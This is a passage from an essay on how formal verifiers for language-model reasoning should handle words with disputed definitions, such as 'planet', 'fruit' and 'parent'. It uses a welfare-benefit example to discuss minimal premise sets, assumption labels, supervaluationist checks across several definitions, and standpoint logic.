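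The rest of the series supports this reading. Part 1 lists requirements, and BFO is one of several ontologies put forward as meeting them. *Middle Architecture Criteria* (2024) lists a rival, TUpper, as Part 4, and *gUFO* (2026) reports that a third, the Unified Foundational Ontology, reached the draft stage as Part 5 in December 2025. It would be odd for the series to include three ontologies if standardization certified the one correct account of what exists.

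But a voluntary standard can become compulsory when a large organization adopts it. Since January 2024, BFO has been a baseline for all formal ontology work in the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Engineers there have to use it even if they agree with Merrill.

The engineer's philosophical objection can have practical consequences for a verifier. BFO divides everything into things that persist through time, such as a lake, and things that unfold in time, such as a storm, and nothing may be both. Suppose a report describes a wave as two metres high and later as lasting ten seconds. If the translating model classifies the wave as an object in the first sentence and as a process in the second, the solver will find a contradiction even though the report is sound. A careful translation would avoid this by using two terms, one for the moving water and one for its motion.

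### Arguing about a word without arguing about facts

Stern's best-known opponent is Mike Brown, who led the team that discovered Eris. The two agree about Pluto's size, its shape and the objects near it. Each also knows exactly what the other means by "planet", so they can seem to have nothing left to disagree about.

In their 2013 paper *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call disputes over how a word should be used "metalinguistic negotiations". One of their examples, from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, is an argument on sports radio over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides know what the horse did, but by calling him an athlete or refusing to, each recommends a way of using the word. The disagreement is real because they can't both get their way, and it can matter a good deal because calling someone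 an athlete brings admiration and a place on lists of great athletes.

Pluto is a good example. Brown tells Pearson that a poor classification "leads you to ask the wrong questions", which is a reason to use the word "planet" in a particular way, not a fact about Pluto. Metzger and colleagues argue in return that grouping round bodies together helps explain geology and the origins of life. Both could be right, because people who study orbits ask different questions from people who study rocks.

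Many of the people involved in these disputes would reject Plunkett and Sundell's account. Metzger and colleagues insist that "planet" is not an arbitrary label and that scientists improve the concept along with their theories. Someone who says that waterboarding is torture also thinks she is talking about waterboarding, not about the English language. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that people may be arguing about how to use a word without realizing it. Their account is at least a good working assumption for a verifier's operators when two parties agree on every fact and still disagree on the verdict. More evidence won't settle that disagreement, so the operators should ask what purpose the word is supposed to serve in the rule.

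The parties may dispute usage too. Brown (2026), in *Sorry, Pluto’s still not a planet*, asks readers to look at the Moon and ask themselves whether it is a planet, and appeals to 500 years of common usage. Metzger and colleagues, who read scientific literature in five languages, found that astronomers kept classifying moons as planets until the 1920s. They think the narrower use began with the public. If so, the two sides are appealing to the habits of different communities, and we can't choose between them by counting speakers.

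Some philosophers try to improve concepts deliberately, which they call conceptual engineering. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen defends the project but argues that nobody controls it. If Putnam is right, a word's meaning depends on experts, its speakers' surroundings and a long history of use, and no individual or committee controls all of these. The IAU, for example, had worldwide publicity and still couldn't change how planetary scientists talked.

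A verifier's designer has more control than the IAU did, because she isn't trying to change English. She can define the predicate Planet however she likes, and the solver will use her definition. Cappelen's objection applies again when the program translates somebody else's sentence into that predicate, as with the zoo's albino raven. *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* (2018) recommends that the IAU rescind its definitions without replacing them. Scientists could manage without an official definition, because they can ask each other what they mean, but a solver needs a formula for any word on which the verdict depends.

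### The people who live with the verdict

The people affected by a definition could decide what it should be. A bad definition hurts them, and they often know things that its drafters overlooked, such as that a man who visits at weekends pays for none of the children's food. But they also have the most to gain. Nix wanted tomatoes to count as fruit because fruit was duty-free, and nobody would let importers write the tariff. Most definitions also help some people and hurt others, as counting stepparents as parents does.

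Nix did get a hearing from someone other than the official who had charged him, and written reasons for the decision. The planetary geologists got neither before the vote. It seems better to give affected people the right to challenge a definition before an independent person than to give them the final say. That right also deals with much of the objection to letting a deploying organization define its own words.

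### One verifier, many purposes

These cases suggest that it is safer to fix a word's meaning for a stated purpose, as the tariff ruling and the jam directive did, than to declare what it means in general. The IAU tried to do both. It limited the definition to its own usage, but the same press release announced that "the Solar System consists of eight 'planets'", and that was what people heard. BFO has a modest purpose as a standard, but its supporters claim much more for it in their writings, and critics mostly attack those larger claims.

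Stating a definition's purpose limits who has to follow it, but the definition can still be wrong for that purpose. Alabama's "substitute father" rule applied to only one welfare programme, yet it was inconsistent with the federal law governing that programme.

The distinction is easy to write in logic. A verifier that serves both jam makers and customs brokers needs two predicates:

∀x (Tomato(x) → FruitForJam(x))

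∀x (Tomato(x) → ¬FruitForTariff(x))

With a single predicate Fruit, these would contradict each other when applied to a tomato. With two predicates, the verifier can accept both and still reject the step from "Tomatoes count as fruit in jam" to "No duty is due on these tomatoes". Specialists keep their vocabularies separate in much the same way. The magazine Astronomy (2018) gives the example of "metal", which astronomers apply to elements that no metallurgist would call metals, such as the oxygen in a star.

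If the predicates are kept separate, the verifier sometimes needs a formula that equates them. For example, when a school's rules adopt the meaning of "parent" from family law, reasoning can properly move from one to the other. If the school hasn't said whether it follows family law, someone has to decide whether it does. This is the ontology matching problem again, except that both terms are now the same English word.

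The choice is harder when a question comes without a purpose, as when someone asks a chatbot whether a stepfather is a parent and doesn't mention a benefit, a school or a family tree. A verifier with a default definition will apply it to everyone who asks this way. With a million such users, the default is in practice a general declaration of what the word means, even if the documentation calls it a convention for one product. Roughly the same thing happened to "planet" when its definition reached the textbooks. The builder's claim to choose the definition is weakest in this case, because the builder knows least about what the users want.

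For casual questions, ordinary usage is the most sensible default because it is probably what the person meant, and a survey can show where it gives no clear answer. For chemistry questions, the verifier can defer to chemists, for the reasons Putnam gives. When money or a legal right depends on the answer, the definition should come from whoever has the authority to grant the right, and it should be open to challenge. In Dana's case, that authority is the legislature or agency responsible for the benefit, so the verifier shouldn't use any definition of "parent" until it knows which benefit she has applied for.

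## How can a verifier show which assumptions its verdict depends on?

If Dana lives only with her stepfather, Victor, a caseworker needs a definition of "parent" to decide her claim. The definition makes no difference if she also lives with her mother. The caseworker can't tell from a bare "valid" which situation Dana is in. The simplest improvement is for the verifier to report that a step is valid relative to a named background, such as the benefit office's current definitions, and to list the unstated premises that the proof used.

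*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to give each answer a certificate that records its derivation and every source premise behind it. A language model translates a text into facts and rules, a checker compares them with the source, and a program derives the answer. If someone withdraws a premise, the system discards the stored conclusions that depend on it. A certificate shows only that the answer follows from the accepted premises, and the researchers didn't save a complete certificate for every answer in their experiments.

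The system also restricts the model to adding facts, such as who lives with whom. The model can't add "Dana qualifies", which only a rule can establish. But if no rule defines "parent", the model could still add "Victor is Dana's parent" and settle that dispute by itself.

On 240 legal questions, a solver working from a single translation got 98.8% right. A stricter version that required two translations to agree got 97.1% right. The stricter version gave two fewer wrong answers, but it left six more questions unanswered and used about 145,000 more tokens (the word fragments that models process).

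In a separate test on contracts, the researchers added a second check of the premises against the source. With a model from DeepSeek, this check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both translations agreed, along with 51 right answers. With another model, Seed, it withheld 8 wrong answers and 14 right ones, which is worthwhile only if giving a wrong answer is much worse than withholding a right one.

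### Finding the premises that matter

When a solver proves a step, it shows that the premises, the background and the negation of the conclusion can't all be true. Many solvers can also return an "unsatisfiable core", a subset of these formulas that can't all be true. The core may include formulas that aren't needed, but a program can remove those one at a time.

Suppose Dana lives with Victor and her mother, and the background contains four statements:

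1. A stepfather is a stepparent.
2. A stepparent is a parent.
3. A mother is a parent.
4. A father is a parent.

The program removes statement 1 and runs the solver again. Dana still qualifies through her mother, so the program leaves statement 1 out. The same happens with statement 2. The proof fails without statement 3, so the program puts it back. Statement 4 makes no difference, so the program leaves it out, and the final list contains only statement 3.

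If the program had tried removing statement 3 first, it would have dropped it, because there is another proof through Victor, and then it would have had to keep statements 1 and 2. Both {3} and {1, 2} are minimal sets, since each is enough for a proof but would not be if any statement were removed. A user who sees only {1, 2} will wrongly think that Dana's benefit depends on how the law treats stepparents.

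Finding one minimal set takes about one solver run per statement, but finding them all can take far longer. If a conclusion depends on 20 separate points and the background has two ways to establish each, there are 2²⁰ minimal sets, just over a million. A verifier can test one disputed statement without finding them all, by removing it and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If the proof fails, the statement belongs to every minimal set, and the verifier can mark it as indispensable.

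*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses minimal sets of conflicting constraints to help a language model repair its own translations. When the model's constraints can't all hold, the system shows it one such set. The model can then correct a constraint that misstates the problem, or keep all the constraints unchanged and report that the problem has no solution. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses cores to find which of a model's successive answers conflict.

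If the core doesn't include the negated conclusion, the premises and the background contradict each other, as they did for Rex the albino raven, and the solver would have "proved" anything. The solver might return a core that includes the negated conclusion even when this contradiction exists, so it is safer to also check the premises and background together without the negated conclusion. The model in *Sequent-Prover* learned to do this whenever both a claim and its negation led to a contradiction. On one problem, this let it recover the right answer where an untrained model had been misled by axioms it had added itself.

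### Labels that record the alternatives

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a way to track alternative proofs as a program finds them. The program gives each conclusion a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "Victor is Dana's parent" holds under {1, 2} and "Dana's mother is her parent" holds under {3}, so the label for "Dana qualifies" lists both sets. If someone rejects statement 2, {3} remains in the label, and the program can conclude that Dana still qualifies without searching for a new proof.

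The program also records which assumptions conflict, so that it doesn't combine them again. It can keep rival definitions because the whole collection doesn't have to be consistent.

De Kleer had worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Those programs assumed that every component worked, and a measurement that contradicted their predictions showed that at least one component in a particular group was faulty. When a reliable report contradicts a verifier's background assumptions, the verifier could likewise conclude that at least one assumption in a particular group is false, instead of rejecting the report.

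Labels also save work when a program has to explore many combinations. One of de Kleer's examples has three yes-or-no choices, each requiring a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14, and de Kleer shows that six are enough. But the labels can become enormous, for the same reason that there can be a million minimal sets.

### Checking several definitions at once

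A verifier can check the same reasoning against several versions of the background and report whether it is valid under all, some or none of them. This shows what the verdict would be under a different definition, which a list of premises doesn't show.

The idea comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words such as "bald". Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. For a blob on the border between pink and red, "The blob is pink" is neither true nor false. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because every admissible line between the two colors puts the blob on only one side.

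Suppose "parent" has three admissible definitions. The narrow one covers biological and adoptive parents, the middle one adds stepparents, and the broad one adds anyone else who is bringing up the child.

| Claim | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana qualifies, living with her mother | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid on all |
| Dana qualifies, living only with Victor | Contradicted | Valid | Valid | Valid on some |
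| Leo qualifies, living only with his grandmother Rosa | Contradicted | Contradicted | Valid | Valid on some |
| Sam qualifies, living only with other students | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Valid on none |

The verifier has to use one definition of "parent" throughout the chain of reasoning. Suppose the benefit is smaller when a parent in the household has a high income, and Victor, the only adult Dana lives with, earns a lot. A chatbot might reason that Dana qualifies because Victor is her parent, and that she gets the full amount because he isn't her parent, so his income doesn't count. Each step is valid under some definition, but no single definition supports the conclusion that she gets the full amount.

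The opposite conclusion, that Dana doesn't get the full amount, follows on all three definitions. On the narrow definition she gets nothing, and on the other two Victor's income reduces the payment. This is enough for an official who only wants to rule out a full payment, but a letter to Dana has to give the specific reason so that she knows what to challenge.

An ordinary solver can find this shared conclusion without the three definitions. If a conclusion follows both when we add "Victor is Dana's parent" and when we add its negation, it also follows without either, because one of them must be true. The separate runs are useful because they let us distinguish "valid on some" from "valid on none", which we can't do with a background that leaves the matter open.

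The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports the objection to supervaluationism that logicians normally want a sentence disambiguated before they apply logic to it. A sentence that would be true on any disambiguation hasn't yet been shown to be true as it stands. The objection is less of a problem for a verifier that reports "valid on all three definitions", because that verdict is about the definitions and not the undefined word. Supervaluationists also have to give up some rules of inference, including proof by contradiction, but a solver that handles each definition separately can keep them.

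### Which definitions are admissible?

Fine treats admissibility as a basic notion, so his theory doesn't tell a designer which definitions to include. Including an absurd definition, on which mothers aren't parents, would prevent Dana's claim from being valid on all definitions even when she lives with her mother. Leaving out the broad definition would make the rejection of Leo's claim look certain.

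In law, courts and legislatures have already narrowed the choice of background assumptions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how earlier rulings limit how later courts may read a law, and how US federal law overrides conflicting state rules. After *King v. Smith*, for example, a verifier checking eligibility for the federal programme Aid to Families with Dependent Children should not have counted Alabama's "substitute father" rule among the admissible assumptions.

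Language models can help find versions that a designer has overlooked. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models each translate ten provisions of EU law into logic. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched concepts across the versions, and a solver searched for combinations of facts on which two versions gave different results. Claude then turned selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge. About half of the 304 pairs of versions with enough in common to compare gave different results on at least one case.

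In one story, a company sells the police a system that sorts people by race from their faces. Four of the models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system, and four others didn't. The versions differed on whether an exception for law enforcement applies only to lawfully acquired data, and legal commentators also disagree about how to read that exception.

Another disagreement, over an unfair gym contract, arose because one model mistakenly required two conditions where the law requires only one. So a lawyer still has to decide whether a version is a possible reading or an error. Vernie and Grabmair note that their method can't find an error that all the versions share, and they found one that two of the models shared.

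Ten disputed words with three definitions each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible backgrounds. But most conclusions depend on only a few of these words. If only three can affect the result, there are at most 27 combinations of definitions to check. The definitions of some words also have to change together. If full-time work starts at 35, 37.5 or 40 hours a week, part-time work ends at the same point, so there are three pairs of definitions to check, not nine. Fine calls links of this kind "penumbral connections".

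### Keeping rival definitions in one system

Sometimes the reasoning needs two definitions at once, for example when a school's rules refer to a benefit. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a logic in which a formula can state that a sentence is true in a particular context. Cyc, a commonsense knowledge base begun in 1984, similarly divides its statements into "microtheories", which may contradict one another. "Tomatoes are fruit" can be true in the context of jam but not in the context of the tariff, and a conclusion from one context can be used in another only when a rule allows it.

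*How to Agree to Disagree* (Gómez Álvarez, Rudolph and Strass, 2022) describes a more recent version, standpoint logic, which borrows from supervaluationism. Its example is two definitions of a forest. One is based on land cover and defines a forest as an ecosystem with at least 20% tree canopy and at least half a hectare of land. The other defines a forest as land that people use in a certain way, so an area that loggers have temporarily cleared is still a forest. Both definitions follow Basic Formal Ontology, in which nothing is both land and an ecosystem. If a designer merges them, every forest has to be both, so the solver can prove that there are no forests.

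She could drop the axiom that separates land from ecosystems, but then the solver could prove that a piece of land is an ecosystem with some other land of its own. Or she could use two predicates, as for the tomatoes, but then she would need two versions of "tropical forest" and of every other kind of forest.

In standpoint logic, she can keep the single word "forest" and mark each statement with its source. The solver can still find the conclusions that follow from both sources. For example, suppose an ecosystem in a city meets the first definition and the land under it meets the second. Both sources then imply that the city contains a forest, although the forest is the ecosystem under one definition and the land under the other.

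The extra computation is moderate, because a program can translate many of these formulas into ordinary logic without making them much longer, then use an existing solver. *Automated reasoning support for Standpoint-OWL 2* (2023) describes a working tool. *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025) extends the approach to conclusions that new information can overturn. It includes an example in which medical bodies define polycystic ovary syndrome by different symptoms.

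The main limit is that the translation works only when "according to family law" applies to a complete sentence. It doesn't cover "Anyone who is a parent according to family law is a parent according to the school", because there the phrase applies to "is a parent" without naming a particular person. The school could instead adopt everything family law says, but then it would also take on family law's other definitions.

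### Weighting premises by agreement

A verifier could also report how many people accept the premises behind a verdict. Suppose 80% of people accept each one. If people accept each premise independently of the others, the share who accept all n of them is 0.8ⁿ. Without independence, the share can range from 80%, when the same people accept every premise, down to 1 − 0.2n (or zero, if that is negative), when different people reject each one.

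| Premises | Lowest possible share | Share if independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 80% |

So with five premises, the same survey results could mean that most people accept the whole proof or that nobody does.

People's judgments of different premises are unlikely to be independent. Someone who counts stepparents as parents is probably also more willing to count stepbrothers as brothers, and a person with strict standards will reject many premises. Both tendencies would make the true share higher than independence predicts, though premises that appeal to opposite kinds of people would make it lower.

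Separate vote shares for each premise, like the confidence values that Cheatham and Hitzler took from their experts, can't show how many people accept all the premises in a proof. To find that number, a designer has to ask the same people about every premise and count those who accept them all. If several minimal sets of premises each prove the conclusion, she should count everyone who accepts at least one whole set.

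Cotnareanu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence against multiplying the probabilities of premises. An earlier system that did this was right on 63% of their FOLIO problems, compared with 88% for their own system, and on 56% of a reading-comprehension test, compared with 84%. But the earlier system also searched a much narrower range of premises, so multiplication may not be the cause of its lower scores.

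Even a correct share is only evidence about what people think. If the benefit's rules define "parent", a survey shouldn't affect Dana's verdict.

### Banning the disputed word

When two people disagree about a verdict, the operators need to know whether they disagree about a word or about the facts. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, but they have nothing left to argue about once they separate two meanings of "goes round". The man does go round the squirrel if the phrase means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing behind it.

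Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed expression and see whether the parties can still find something relevant to disagree about. Suppose two caseworkers disagree about whether Victor is Dana's parent, and they may no longer use the word "parent". If one thinks Victor moved out in March and the other thinks he hasn't, at least part of their dispute is factual. If they agree about where he lives, what he pays for and whether he has adopted Dana, their dispute is probably verbal.

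In an ordinary conversation they could then drop the subject. Chalmers points out that people can't do this when a law or contract uses the word, because what counts as "marriage" or "murder" can seriously affect people's lives. For a verifier, the test mainly helps decide who should handle the case. Someone can check Victor's address, but only the authority responsible for the benefit can settle the definition. The caseworkers might still disagree about whether children like Dana *ought* to get the benefit. They can state that disagreement without the word "parent", and checking an address or a dictionary won't resolve it.

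A language model could rewrite each side's reasons without the disputed word, and a solver could then check whether the rewritten claims conflict. This might work better than Allen and Groth's method, in which a model judged explanations that still contained the word. Researchers would have to compare the results with people's own answers, since a model could easily change a claim while rewriting it.

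Even after the caseworkers replace "parent" with "someone who is bringing her up", they might disagree about what that phrase means. Some words also have no good definition. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that whales are fish, although he knows that they have lungs and warm blood. Chalmers notes that Ishmael and the biologist Linnaeus might agree about whales without either having a clear definition of "fish". They could still pass the test by describing the animal, but a program that replaces words with definitions would have no definition to use.

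### Will anyone read the assumptions?

Most users want one answer, and many will probably ignore a long list of assumptions. Vernie and Grabmair thought people could hardly interpret long lists of the cases their solver found, so they grouped similar cases and selected 148 across the ten provisions to turn into stories. They didn't test the stories on lawyers or check how accurately the model had written them, so their study doesn't show that grouping cases and writing stories solves the problem.

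*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues against giving just one answer. When a judge asks a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", the reply can look like a fact about English even though the model has chosen among several readings. The judge then doesn't see the other readings or the reasons a court would normally give for choosing between them. This is a good argument for keeping this information, but it isn't evidence that anyone will read it.

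A verifier doesn't have to show every assumption to every user. If a step is valid on all the admissible definitions, it can report "valid" and show the details on request. If the result depends on the definition, it can display the question that settles which definition applies, such as "Does this benefit count a stepfather as a parent?" A caseworker can answer that, or send it to someone who can, without reading a list of premises.

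The full list is worth storing even if no claimant ever opens it. An appeal tribunal could use it to see why Dana lost. If a court changed the definition, the office could also use the stored lists to find which past cases to rerun, including those of people who never appealed.
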